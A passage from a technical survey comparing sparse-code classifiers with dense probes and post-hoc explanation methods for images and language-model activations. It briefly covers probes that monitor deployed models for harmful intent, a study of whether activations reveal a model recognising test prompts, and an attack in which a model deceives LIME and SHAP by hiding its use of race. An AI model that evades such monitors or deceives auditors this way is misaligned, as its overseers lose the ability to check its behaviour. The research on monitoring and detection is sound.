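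| Label-free model | 86.4 | 65.1 | 62.4 | 71.3 |

The method of Rao and colleagues, the clearest example of a sparse-code classifier here, loses 1.2 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10, 2.6 on CIFAR-100 and 3.8 on birds. The label-free model loses nearly 10 points on birds. It scored 74.3 per cent on the same photographs in the first table because its embeddings there came from a network trained on birds. So the choice of image network can matter more than the choice of explanation method, and accuracies from different papers are often not comparable.

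Tapli and colleagues systematically varied the networks in their concept bottleneck models, which take embeddings from one network and learn concept scores from a second model that, like CLIP, compares images with text. With a ResNet-50, a standard image network from 2016, the dense probe reached 91.3 per cent accuracy on ImageNet100. The bottleneck model reached between 85.6 and 90.1 per cent, depending on which model supplied the concept scores. With Perception Encoder, a much newer network, the dense probe reached 96.6 per cent and the best bottleneck model 96.1. Better embeddings therefore raised accuracy and narrowed the gap between the dense probe and the best bottleneck model.

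The loss of accuracy was far larger on Places365, where a ResNet-50 bottleneck model scored 35.4 per cent and the dense probe 47.3. Tapli and colleagues had already trained the bottleneck model's classifier to imitate the dense probe's outputs as well as to predict the labels, which added about 2 points on Places365 and 3 on ImageNet100. They warn that models trained this way still need checking for leakage, which seems right, since nothing ties the dense probe's outputs to the meanings of the concepts' names.

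Limiting the number of weights also reduces accuracy. *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) compares models with about 30 non-zero weights per class. An ordinary dense classifier was the most accurate on every dataset, but when restricted to 30 weights per class it did poorly, and worse than the label-free model. Named concepts can evidently work better than the network's own features when a classifier may use only 30 features per class.

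Sparsity can also hurt tasks other than classification. Qin and colleagues' CLIP model, trained to be sparse from the start, matched an ordinary one on average zero-shot accuracy but was worse at finding the right caption for a photograph. It ranked a correct caption first for 59.9 per cent of photographs, compared with 62.7 per cent for the ordinary model and 57.0 per cent for a still sparser one. Qin and colleagues suspect that sparse models focus on the main subject, while captions often mention several things. If so, classification benchmarks, which usually test recognition of one main subject, make short codes look better than they are.

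### With only a few training images

Concept-based classifiers do best against dense probes when labelled images are scarce. *Attribute-formed Class-specific Concept Space* (2025) describes a model that clearly outperformed a dense probe on CLIP for food, birds, aircraft and flowers with very few examples per class. A dense probe has to learn which directions matter from those examples, whereas a list of concepts written for the classes already contains some of that knowledge.

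Gong and colleagues trained PCBM-ReD with 1 to 16 labelled images per class, and on average it was 5 points more accurate than LaBo, an earlier concept bottleneck model whose concepts come from GPT-3. Two design choices help explain the lead. They chose the concepts using all the training images, though without their labels, and they started the classifier from the text embeddings of the class names, so it could classify reasonably well before training on any labelled images. HCEP, the tree search of Nguyen and colleagues, also had its accuracy advantage when there were few training images.

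### Skin lesions

People ask for explanations most often in medicine, and one of Gong and colleagues' 11 datasets is medical. HAM10000 contains close-up photographs of pigmented skin lesions in seven categories, including melanoma. PCBM-ReD classified 81.4 per cent of the test images correctly, the same as LaBo, while the dense probe got 83.2 per cent, a difference of about 18 of 1,005 images. *V2C-CBM* gives similar figures, with 82.9 per cent for the dense probe and 80.8 per cent for LaBo.

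These accuracies are less impressive than they sound, because most of the images in HAM10000 show ordinary moles. A program that always answered "mole" would be right about 67 per cent of the time. Overall accuracy also doesn't show how many melanomas a model misses, which a doctor would want to know first.

The explanations are less convincing than the accuracy. For one melanoma, the strongest concepts were "brownish-red patch and white surrounding area", "darker brown center" and "multicomponent pigmented lesion". For an ordinary mole, they included "notched and irregular shape", although dermatologists treat an irregular outline as a warning sign of melanoma. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that general-purpose language models may struggle to describe skin tumours in the proper terms. The 39 volunteers who rated the explanations saw everyday subjects such as birds, food and flowers, so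 nobody has shown that these concepts would help a dermatologist.

### How many atoms to show

Most of the accuracy comes from the first few atoms. On ImageNet, the first nine add an average of 7 points each, while the next 41 add only about 7 points in total. Going from about ten atoms to 30 adds 7 points on CIFAR-100 and fewer than 3 on CIFAR-10 and Places365. Bhalla and colleagues recommend 10 to 30 atoms, based on what people can take in, and that range therefore suits these four datasets well. For CIFAR-10, nine atoms are enough for most purposes.

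On birds, by contrast, accuracy rises by 32 points between 10 and 155 atoms, so any explanation short enough for people to read leaves accuracy far below its full level. All 208 atoms give about 75 per cent, no more than 155 do, so the limit comes from the dictionary rather than the length of the explanation. Better bird concepts or a better image network would raise that limit, and might also make the short codes more useful.

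The stated length of an explanation can also be smaller than the number of atoms or concepts the classifier uses. In *CFM* (2026), a sparse autoencoder computes a separate code for each of an image's 196 patches, and the classifier receives each atom's maximum and average coefficient over all patches. Even if each patch uses only a few atoms, the whole image may use hundreds. PCBM-ReD similarly shows people three concepts, while its classifier uses at least 650.

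It is better to train the classifier on codes of the same length as the explanations people will see. A nine-atom explanation from a nine-atom classifier is complete, because nothing else about the picture affected the score. Nine atoms taken from a fifty-atom code leave out the other 41 contributions, which may have decided the prediction.

The explanation length can vary from picture to picture. Chattopadhyay and colleagues mention stopping once the residual is short enough, which would give cluttered photographs longer explanations. But a short residual doesn't mean the class is clear, as the example with the dog and the lighting shows. One could also train both a nine-atom and a fifty-atom classifier and compare their predictions. If the two disagree about a picture, something outside the short list matters.

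## Classifiers on language-model activations

Sparse-code classifiers can also flag a property of a text, for example that an email is spam or that a request has a harmful purpose. In that case, x comes from inside a language model. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a vector for each token at every layer. These vectors are its activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the activations of one layer turns x into a code z, and a linear classifier computes the score

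s = b + Σ_j w_j z_j

With two classes, the classifier needs only one weight per atom, and it flags the text if the score is above a threshold. Another language model usually names the atoms after reading texts that activate them.

The main alternative is again a dense probe, here b + v · x with a learned vector v. It needs no SAE and costs almost nothing to run on a language model that is already processing the text. The two methods are closely related, because x is the sum of Dz and the residual:

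v · x = (Dᵀv) · z + v · (x − Dz)

Every dense probe's score is therefore a weighted sum of the code's coefficients, one per atom, plus a term for the residual. A classifier that uses only a few atoms omits most of this sum, which helps only if the omitted terms are mostly misleading. The encoder can also help because it is nonlinear. For example, if one coefficient is ReLU(x₁) and another is ReLU(−x₁), where x₁ is the first entry of x, they add up to |x₁|, which no linear probe on x can compute.

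### One code for a whole text

A text of 200 tokens has 200 codes, but the classifier takes a single list of numbers. The simplest solution is to use only the last token's code. The last token's activation can carry information about all the tokens before it, so this loses less information than one might expect.

Pooling combines the codes of all the tokens instead of using only the last token's code. Suppose a text has three tokens, with coefficients of 0, 6 and 0 for "disease" and 0, 0 and 3 for "question". The last token gives 0 for "disease" and 3 for "question", the average gives 2 and 1, and the maximum gives 6 and 3. Averaging dilutes a brief mention in a long text, while max-pooling keeps its largest coefficient.

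Max-pooling suits sparse codes better than raw activations, whose individual entries mean little. A dense probe can instead learn which tokens matter. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, describe an attention probe of this kind, with the score

s = Σ_t a_t (v · x_t), where a = softmax(q · x₁, q · x₂, …)

Here x_t is the activation for token t. The learned vector q determines how much weight each token gets, and v determines how its activation counts for or against the property.

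### Choosing the atoms by their class means

An SAE can have anywhere from several thousand to a million atoms, and nobody could read a classifier with a weight for each. The usual shortcut is to rank the atoms by

m_j = |average of z_j over positive texts − average of z_j over negative texts|

where the positive texts are the training texts that have the property. The developer keeps the k atoms with the largest m_j and trains a linear classifier on them. Unlike OMP, this selection uses the labels, and the classifier uses the same k atoms for every text. An explanation therefore never has more than k entries, and usually has fewer because some of the k coefficients are zero.

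The ranking favours atoms with large coefficients. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) gives an example from a study of whether a small language model's activations distinguish test prompts from ordinary use. One atom averaged 42.1 on test prompts and 36.1 on ordinary ones, a difference of 6.0. Another averaged 6.15 and 1.30, a difference of 4.85. The first atom ranks higher, although its average was only a sixth higher on test prompts and the second atom's was almost five times as high.

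Choi and colleagues correct for this by dividing each atom's coefficients by their average non-zero value before comparing the classes. Tyagi and Heimersheim mention earlier evidence that such rescaling helps with fewer than 32 atoms and matters little with more. They kept 1,024 atoms and did not rescale. That number of atoms is fine for accuracy but far too large for an explanation.

### Anthropic's preliminary study

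The first encouraging results came from the AI company Anthropic in 2024. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to tell harmful prompts about biology from harmless ones. They asked readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments a colleague mentions at a lab meeting.

The training prompts were synthetic. On other synthetic prompts, classifiers on SAE atoms with max-pooling were about as accurate as dense probes, or slightly better. On a set called "human", dense probes that used only the last token did slightly better. The atoms had their clearest advantage on prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or re-encoded in base64, which turns text into strings of letters and digits. On these prompts, the SAE classifier had an AUC of 0.96 and the dense probe 0.90. AUC is the probability that a classifier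 scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

These results depended on choices that a developer might not get right the first time. The SAE had to be trained on extra biology text, and the prompts needed the same markers for user and assistant turns as the language model's training data. Max-pooling also gave the classifier roughly 100 times as many active atoms per prompt as the last token alone, so the codes were much less sparse than the SAE's per-token setting suggests. Bricken and colleagues suspected that the extra atoms made it easier to overfit the synthetic prompts.

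They also gave the classifier the output of a second classifier, trained on the residual. This closed the gap wherever the atoms had done worse than a dense probe. Surprisingly, the residual alone did about as well as the atoms or the raw activations. They suggest that the ℓ1 penalty shrinks the atoms' coefficients, which leaves a little of every active atom in the residual. If so, good accuracy from the residual doesn't prove that the dictionary lacks important concepts.

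### A test on 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether such advantages hold more generally. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline was on the front page or whether a name belongs to a basketball player. In most experiments, the classifiers used the last token's activation in the language model Gemma-2-9B, and the SAE classifiers had 16 or 128 atoms.

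Kantamneni and colleagues' "quiver of arrows" test imitates a practitioner who, for each task, picks the method that does best on validation data and uses it on the test data. They first ran the test with five methods on raw activations, including logistic regression, nearest neighbours and a small neural network, and then added classifiers based on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). If the SAE classifiers are useful, adding them should raise the average test score. Reporting only the best SAE on the test data would be misleading, because with enough SAEs one of them will win by luck.

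With plenty of balanced training data, an SAE classifier was the chosen method on 14 of the 113 tasks, but the average test AUC fell slightly. That isn't surprising, since a dense probe can learn a good direction from so much data. Kantamneni and colleagues expected atoms to help more when learning is difficult, so they created four harder settings:

- scarce data, with as few as two training examples
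- unbalanced classes, with positive examples making up between 5 and 95 per cent
- wrong labels, with up to half of them flipped
- shifted test data, such as translated texts or cartoon characters in place of historical figures

SAE classifiers gave no meaningful average gain in any of these settings, even though they were sometimes the chosen method on as many as 40 tasks when data was scarce or unbalanced. Validation scores can't be trusted when labels are wrong or the data has shifted, so Kantamneni and colleagues compared one SAE classifier directly with logistic regression in those settings. The SAE classifier was often worse on shifted data.

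One of the shifted tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". The best atom had an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all. Atoms differ in which languages they cover, and readers can't tell this from an atom's English name. A classifier with many atoms may include some that work across languages, which could explain why Anthropic's result on translated prompts seems to contradict this one.

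Kantamneni and colleagues also found a likely reason for Anthropic's more positive results. Bricken and colleagues had max-pooled the raw activations entry by entry, which is a weak baseline. When Kantamneni and colleagues compared max-pooled SAE classifiers with methods that used only the last token, the SAE classifiers did better on 19.6 per cent of the tasks they tried, up from 2.2 per cent without pooling. Adding attention probes to the baselines reduced this to 8.7 per cent, so more than half of the apparent advantage had come from giving the SAE classifier access to more of the text.

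### Harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tested how well SAE classifiers detect when a user wants help with something harmful. They trained the classifiers on one collection of prompts and tested them on others, whose wording hid a harmful purpose, or made a harmless request look harmful, in ways the training data had not covered. They expected a classifier with few atoms to ignore accidental patterns in the training data and so do better on unfamiliar prompts.

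Dense probes were nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts. The best single SAE atom did worse, although training the SAE further on chat conversations helped. SAE classifiers with five or more atoms were nearly perfect on familiar prompts and usually only slightly worse than the dense probe on unfamiliar ones.

The team then decided to give SAE research a lower priority. It said that this experiment alone would not have justified the decision, which it based on several disappointing results, including those of Kantamneni and colleagues.

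### What the gap shows

Interpretability researchers Neel Nanda, who took part in both studies, and Sam Marks disagreed publicly about how to interpret the gap between SAE classifiers and dense probes. Nanda would have accepted SAE classifiers that performed only slightly worse than the probes. In his view, a large gap suggests that the SAE has not found the right concepts, either because the SAE is poor or because the language model has no single concept of harmful intent.

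Marks replied that even a perfect SAE might not produce sparse classifiers that generalise much better than dense probes. He thinks such experiments test a different hypothesis, that classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts. This hypothesis could be false even if every atom were exactly right.

The equation for the dense probe supports part of his argument. With a perfect SAE, the residual is zero, so the dense probe is a linear classifier that uses all of the right concepts. If harmful intent consists of many separate concepts, such as fraud, weapons and stalking, a classifier limited to five atoms will miss some of them even if the SAE is perfect.

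Smith and colleagues also trained probes on the SAE's reconstructions, and these did only slightly worse than probes on the original activations, so most of the information about harmful intent must survive in the code. The SAE lacks a small set of atoms that fully captures this information. This fits Nanda's conclusion about missing concepts but doesn't show whether the SAE is the cause. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* found something similar. Its dense probe could predict whether a prompt was a test, but no atom had a cosine above 0.20 with the probe's direction, so no single atom accounted for more than 4 per cent of the direction's squared length.

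Marks thinks a fairer test is to let people read the atoms' names and remove those irrelevant to the task. He and his colleagues had done this with a classifier that guesses professions from short biographies. Profession and gender were correlated in the training data, and removing the gender atoms made the classifier rely less on gender. They didn't need labelled examples in which profession and gender did not follow this pattern, which retraining a dense probe would require.

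The case for this approach has also weakened. Marks acknowledges that deleting gendered words works well on the same task, so the task was easier than he had thought. Another participant in the discussion doubted that developers would often be unable to collect the missing examples, given that interpretability takes effort too. Deleting irrelevant concepts backfired in Enouen and Galhotra's image experiments.

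Kantamneni and colleagues tried a small automated version on three of their shifted tasks. They had a language model rank eight atoms by relevance and removed the least relevant. Keeping only the top atom instead of all eight raised the AUC by 0.024 on the "living room" task and by 0.052 on another, while the third task seemed to need all eight. These gains were much smaller than the losses from the shift, so irrelevant atoms were evidently a minor problem compared with relevant atoms that stopped responding.

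### Finding spurious cues

SAE classifiers have been more useful for finding faults in training data. In Anthropic's study, one atom responded to formatting instructions for academic papers and had a large negative weight, so it counted towards "harmless". It was active in 10 to 15 per cent of the prompts in three synthetic sets, and most of those prompts were harmless. Removing the atom and retraining the classifier lowered accuracy on most of the synthetic sets but made no difference on the "human" set, as one would expect if the link between formatting and harmlessness was an accident of how the synthetic prompts were made.

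The Google DeepMind team found a similar problem. One of the best atoms for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because the harmless prompts included questions while the harmful ones were all instructions. The team removed such differences before running its main comparison, so the dense probe also benefited from what the team had learned from the SAE. The comparison therefore understates how useful the SAE was to the project.

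Kantamneni and colleagues found two more cases:

- In a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts, an atom for full stops and other punctuation had an AUC of 0.82. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human ones in a space.
- In CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, an atom for ungrammatical text often disagreed with the labels. When three language models judged 1,000 of the sentences, their majority verdict contradicted 25 per cent of the labels. On these sentences, the single atom was more accurate than a classifier with 128 atoms, which in turn was clearly more accurate than the dense probe.

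The ranking on CoLA makes sense because the SAE was trained without the labels, and a classifier with a single atom has little capacity to fit errors in them. Over all the sentences, however, the three were about equally accurate.

Dense probes could also reveal both problems. For the ChatGPT dataset, Kantamneni and colleagues ran the dense probe on 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text and found that it responded most to punctuation. But in a blog post, Kantamneni and Engels say that such problems were considerably easier to find with atoms, because tools for browsing them already exist. They also expect their method for dense probes to miss a cue that is only the second or third most important. A code has a real advantage here, because an SAE classifier lists separately the cues that a dense probe mixes in one direction.

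Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, used this advantage to audit a detector of AI-written peer reviews. The detector was almost always right, which made them suspicious. One of its strongest atoms responded to double colons after bold section headings and was active in 54,293 GPT-4o reviews but only 11 human reviews. Another responded to the words "seem" and "seems" in opinions about a paper and was active in 59,993 human reviews and 1,133 AI reviews.

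It isn't obvious that the detector should drop either cue. The use of "seems" may be a lasting difference between people and current models, whereas the double colons could disappear with the next version of GPT. Dugan and colleagues let whoever runs the detector decide case by case. Someone accused of submitting an AI-written review could at least argue about a double colon, which they couldn't do with an unexplained score.

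Audits of this kind depend on the atoms' names, which are sometimes wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found an atom that identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatically generated name was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Dugan and colleagues kept only atoms whose descriptions predicted their activity with a correlation of at least 0.7, but an informal check suggested that about half of the descriptions they examined were still too broad. For example, a description might mention a word without saying that the atom responds to it only after another particular word.

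### Recent detectors

Dugan and colleagues built their general detector of AI-written text from atoms at four layers of the language model Gemma-2-2B. They used max-pooling and a penalty that drives most of the classifier's weights to zero. They compared the detector with a copy of Gemma fine-tuned for the task and with a classifier based on counts of punctuation, grammar and function words. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for text like the training data and for two collections unlike it.

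| Detector | Familiar text | COLING test set | RAID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Gemma | 98.0 | 75.2 | 89.3 |
| Atoms of the fine-tuned Gemma | 96.8 | 75.4 | 93.2 |
| Atoms of the original Gemma | 89.4 | 80.9 | 89.8 |
| Atoms of the original Gemma, SAE trained further on the task's texts | 91.0 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| Counts of punctuation, grammar and function words | 77.9 | 72.0 | 73.5 |

On the COLING test set, the best SAE detector beats the fine-tuned model by 17 points. The sparse code can't fully explain this gain, because the fine-tuned model's atoms do no better there than the model itself. Much of the improvement seems to come from using the activations of the original Gemma, which fine-tuning had not narrowed to the training data. A dense probe on those activations might do just as well, but the main comparison doesn't include one. Dugan and colleagues present interpretability as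 the main benefit, and describe earlier SAE classifiers as on par with dense probes.

The atoms have a clearer advantage in a detector already in use. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a filter that Goodfire, an interpretability company, built for the Japanese technology company Rakuten. The filter finds names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to Rakuten's AI agents. For privacy reasons, Goodfire trained it only on synthetic messages. On real messages, the SAE classifiers found more of the personal data than dense probes did, including attention probes.

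Goodfire suggests several reasons why its results differed from those of earlier studies. The shift from synthetic to real messages may have been larger, its SAE had relatively few atoms, the task was to label individual tokens, and many of the messages were in Japanese. In a separate comparison on English data alone, the SAE classifier didn't beat the dense probe.

This evidence comes from Goodfire, a company that sells such tools. A much smaller fine-tuned language model matched the SAE classifier on one measure and beat it on another. Goodfire's best SAE classifier was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, so its predictions can't be explained as a short sum of contributions, even though each input is an atom.

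*Qwen-Scope* (2026) uses a classifier with no weights. It picks the few atoms that are active in toxic texts much more often than in clean ones, and flags a text if any of them is active on any token. The F1 score for English was above 0.90, and using more than a few atoms hardly helped. Each flag can be explained by just one atom and the token that activated it. However, the score is for the layer that did best on the test texts, so it is probably slightly optimistic. Selecting the atoms also took 4,000 labelled texts, which is enough to train an ordinary probe.

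In *ClasSAE*, Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026) train an SAE together with a table that assigns atoms to classes. The score for a class is roughly the share of an input's active atoms that the table assigns to it, so the SAE needs no separate classifier. They tested this mainly on CLIP's image embeddings, so it is not yet clear how well it works for text. Atoms labelled only with classes may also give empty explanations, as class names do in a text dictionary.

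*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, a tool for inspecting an existing text classifier. For example, a user can ask which atoms are active in science articles that the classifier misclassifies as business news. In a pilot study, five doctoral students found the tool's rankings of atoms helpful. But they saw only short excerpts, so they couldn't always tell whether the classifier or the label was wrong. Some also found atoms they couldn't interpret, or whose behaviour they couldn't reproduce with their own text.

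### Where the comparison with dense probes stands

When a developer knows which property to detect and has good labels, a dense probe is still the strongest baseline. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) accept this in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, but argue that SAEs are better suited to finding concepts that nobody has specified in advance. The spurious cues, such as double colons, are concepts of this kind.

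Peng and colleagues attribute the weaker accuracy to information lost in reconstruction. This loss limits the best possible classifier, but a linear classifier can still gain from a nonlinear encoder, so their argument doesn't rule out results like Goodfire's.

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) conclude that the choice of baseline strongly affects whether SAE classifiers look better. They warn against attributing every disagreement between studies to the baseline, because the studies also differ in their models, data and methods of selecting atoms. A fair comparison would give the SAE classifier and the baseline the same activations and labels, and let both use all the tokens.

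The 113 datasets have become a benchmark for new dictionaries. Choi and colleagues and Noroozi and colleagues both use them to evaluate dictionaries through classifiers that use a few selected atoms. A higher score shows that one dictionary is better than another for this purpose, but not that it beats a dense probe. The score is also weak evidence that the atoms are meaningful, because random dictionaries have scored about as well as trained ones on similar tests.

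*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) mentions SAEs, attention, and moving averages over tokens among the ways to improve on simple linear probes for monitoring a deployed language model. A developer can also use atoms to find spurious cues in the training data, remove them, and then train a dense probe on the cleaned data. This may give the best accuracy, but the atoms don't explain individual decisions because the probe doesn't use them.

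## Compared with explaining a black-box model afterwards

A developer who keeps a dense probe or a large neural network for its accuracy can still try to explain its predictions afterwards. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) describes post-hoc methods as taking the trained model as given. These methods therefore leave the model's accuracy unchanged, but their explanations of the model may be wrong.

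The methods are easier to compare on a toy black box that outputs 1, for "zebra", when a picture contains both stripes and an animal, and 0 otherwise. Its output is s × a, where s is 1 if stripes are present and 0 if not, and a is defined the same way for an animal. For a picture with both, an explanation has to divide the credit for the output of 1 between the stripes and the animal.

### LIME, Shapley values and gradients

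Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*. It imitates the black box near one input with a short linear formula:

1. Split the input into parts a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in an image.
2. Make thousands of copies of the input with random parts removed or greyed out.
3. Run the black box on every copy.
4. Fit a linear model g that predicts the black box's output f from the parts that are present, using at most K parts.

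The fit minimises Σ π(u) (f(u) − g(u))² over the copies u, where the weight π(u) is larger for copies closer to the original. Ribeiro and colleagues choose the K parts with a lasso, then refit the parts' weights by least squares. The result is a short list of items with weights, much like the explanation from a sparse-code classifier, but g only approximates the model that makes the prediction.

For the toy model, with all four combinations of s and a weighted equally, LIME gives −0.25 + 0.5s + 0.5a. This formula divides the credit evenly between s and a, but it yields 0.75 for the zebra picture instead of 1.

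Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among the players. The method adds the parts of the input one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each part changes the output. In the toy model, stripes add 0 if they come before the animal and 1 if they come after it, so their Shapley value is 0.5. The animal also gets 0.5. The values always add up to the difference between the outputs for the full input and an empty one.

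Twenty parts have about a million combinations, so SHAP, the usual family of tools for this, samples combinations or uses the structure of a particular kind of model. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) reports that LIME takes more computation than model-specific versions of SHAP, and that SHAP was more stable in its tests.

Gradient methods need access to the model's weights. The simplest one computes how much the class score would change if each pixel changed slightly, and displays the result as a heatmap called a saliency map. If s and a can vary continuously, the gradient is 1 for stripes and 1 for the animal, a total of 2 for an output of 1. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from an empty picture to the full one and multiplies it by the change in the input, which gives 0.5 for each. A related method, layer-wise relevance propagation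 (LRP), passes the output back through the network and divides it at every layer among the inputs that contributed to it.

### Rudin's case for building interpretability in

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues against relying on post-hoc explanations in areas like criminal justice and medicine. If an explanation matched the black box on every input, it could replace the black box. Any other explanation must be wrong for some inputs. One that agrees with the black box on 90 per cent of inputs is wrong on the other 10 per cent, and the user doesn't know which ones.

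An explanation can match a black-box model's predictions while using different features, so agreement between the two doesn't show how the model works. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of the same. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, and COMPAS may use only those. ProPublica's model therefore does not show how COMPAS computes its scores.

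Explanations of the toy model have a similar problem. Suppose another black box outputs the average of s and a instead of their product. It also outputs 1 for the zebra picture, and Shapley values and integrated gradients again give s and a 0.5 each. But for striped wallpaper, the original model outputs 0 and the other outputs 0.5. So an explanation can add up exactly to the output without showing which rule produced it.

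Rudin proposes using a model that people can read in the first place. She argues that such a model need not be less accurate, at least when the data consist of features that are already meaningful. According to her, a model with three rules about age and past crimes predicts new arrests as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms on fixed data differed by at most 1 per cent. Being able to interpret the results led to much larger improvements because it exposed errors in the data.

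Ribeiro and colleagues had already accepted that a simple explanation can't match a complex model everywhere. A LIME explanation only has to match the model near one input, and a user could measure its fit on the altered copies of that input and ignore it if the fit is poor. The researchers also tested LIME on sparse linear models and decision trees with ten or fewer relevant features, all known in advance, and it found more than 90 per cent of those features. This is encouraging, but people can largely understand such simple models without LIME.

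### How often the explanations fail

LIME and SHAP can explain the same model's predictions differently. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compared them on a model of credit risk. Eight of the ten most important features were the same, but their order differed a lot, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.43. LIME's most important feature, owning a home, was eleventh according to SHAP, so an applicant who asked for the main reason would get a different answer depending on the tool.

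LIME's ranking also changes between runs on the same input, because LIME alters the copies at random. The change is often small. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.944 between repeated runs.

*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) compared explanations across models that predict about equally well. For each pair of models, the test checked whether differences in the explanations matched differences in how the models reacted to changed features. About 14 per cent of the applicable pairs failed with both LIME and SHAP. On wine-quality data, LIME ranked the same feature first for all 27 models on almost every input, although the models came from two families. SHAP found differences in the models' top features, so LIME may have been too crude to detect them.

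Rudin shows two heatmaps for a photograph of a dog, one explaining "Siberian husky" and the other "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. Papers usually print only the heatmap for the correct class, so readers don't notice the similarity. As a sanity check, Julius Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's trained weights with random ones. Some kinds of heatmap barely changed, so they can't have depended much on what the network had learned. Plain gradients passed the check.

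An attacker can also deceive LIME and SHAP. Both methods run the model on altered inputs, which often look unlike any real data. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) describe an attack by Dylan Slack and colleagues (2020) that exploits this. The attacker's model uses a forbidden feature, such as race, for real inputs and an innocent one for inputs that look artificial. Because the explanation depends heavily on the artificial inputs, it shows the innocent feature.

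Replacing pixels with concepts doesn't solve these problems. Kumar and Ahuja tested seven post-hoc methods that find concepts inside a trained image network. They multiplied each concept's strength by its stated importance, added up the products for each class, and compared the sums with the network's actual outputs. They reason that a reader does roughly this calculation when connecting the explanation to the prediction.

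None of the methods passed. With five concepts per class on Caltech101, the sums from a method called ICE gave the same top class as the network for 98.9 per cent of images, but they put an average of 63 per cent of the probability on the wrong classes. Sparse autoencoders did best, with about 20 per cent misplaced. When the network estimated people's ages from photographs, the autoencoder's sums differed from the network's estimates by 3.7 years on average, and another method's by 32.6.

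Kumar and Ahuja's test is strict, because several of the methods were meant to reconstruct the network's activations and run the rest of the network on them. But older tests were too lenient. In one, which trained a small network to turn concepts into predictions, completely random concepts reached 97.6 per cent agreement with the model. A sparse-code classifier would pass Kumar and Ahuja's test trivially, since its class score is the sum used in the test plus a bias.

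Concept explanations can also depend on the pictures used to define the concepts. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) explained the same scene classifier using two collections of labelled images. The top concepts for "hockey arena" were "grandstand", "goal", "ice rink" and "scoreboard" with one collection, and "plaything" and "road" with the other.

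They also found that concepts are often no easier to recognise than the classes they are supposed to explain. All five top concepts for "bathroom", including "toilet" and "shower", were harder for a linear classifier to learn than the class itself. It is therefore doubtful that the network identified the bathroom by first recognising a toilet. The same doubt applies to a sparse-code classifier, whose encoder could give "toilet" a high coefficient because CLIP has recognised a bathroom.

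### What a sparse-code classifier doesn't solve

A sparse-code classifier meets Rudin's demand only in the step from the code to the prediction, because CLIP remains a black box. Her best evidence comes from tables with columns such as age and number of past crimes, not from embeddings. Finding out why "aquatic animal" got a high coefficient for the cockroach on a blue background would require a post-hoc method, such as a heatmap for that coefficient, which would have all the weaknesses of other heatmaps.

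Ozdemir and colleagues made heatmaps of this kind for the concepts in EZPC, their method for explaining CLIP's predictions. In photographs of indigo buntings, the heatmap for "a blue-gray body" peaked on the bird 96.7 per cent of the time, compared with 1.7 per cent for "a red face". This is a useful check, but they reported these figures for only one species and two concepts.

Another objection is that a sparse-code classifier replaces the model someone wanted to understand. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) points out that models built to be interpretable have a newly trained last step, so the explained model is no longer the deployed one.

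A hospital choosing a new system can deploy the sparse-code classifier itself, so the model being explained is the one in use, if it accepts some loss of accuracy. An auditor examining a system that a company already uses can't do this. Training a sparse-code classifier on the same data and treating its weights as the company's reasons would repeat ProPublica's mistake.

### DictXAI: a sparse code in front of the black box

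DictXAI, the method from *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, is designed for the auditor's situation. Its atoms are patterns in the input itself, such as pen strokes or waveforms, instead of directions in an embedding. It works as follows:

1. Code the input x over the dictionary with a lasso.
2. Add the residual as an extra atom, d₀ = x − Dz, with a coefficient of 1.
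3. Give the sum of all the atoms to the black box and divide its output among them with an ordinary post-hoc method.

With the extra atom the sum is exactly x, so the output doesn't change.

A simple way to divide the output is to remove one atom at a time:

R_j = f(x) − f(x − z_j d_j)

If the black box is linear, with f(x) = v · x, this equals z_j (v · d_j). That is a coefficient times a weight, like the contribution in a sparse-code classifier. For a nonlinear black box, these amounts need not add up to the output, so DictXAI can use Shapley values, integrated gradients or LRP instead. With LRP, every pixel first gets a share R_i of the output, and the atoms then split it in proportion to how much of the pixel each supplies:

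R_j = Σ_i (z_j d_ji / x_i) R_i

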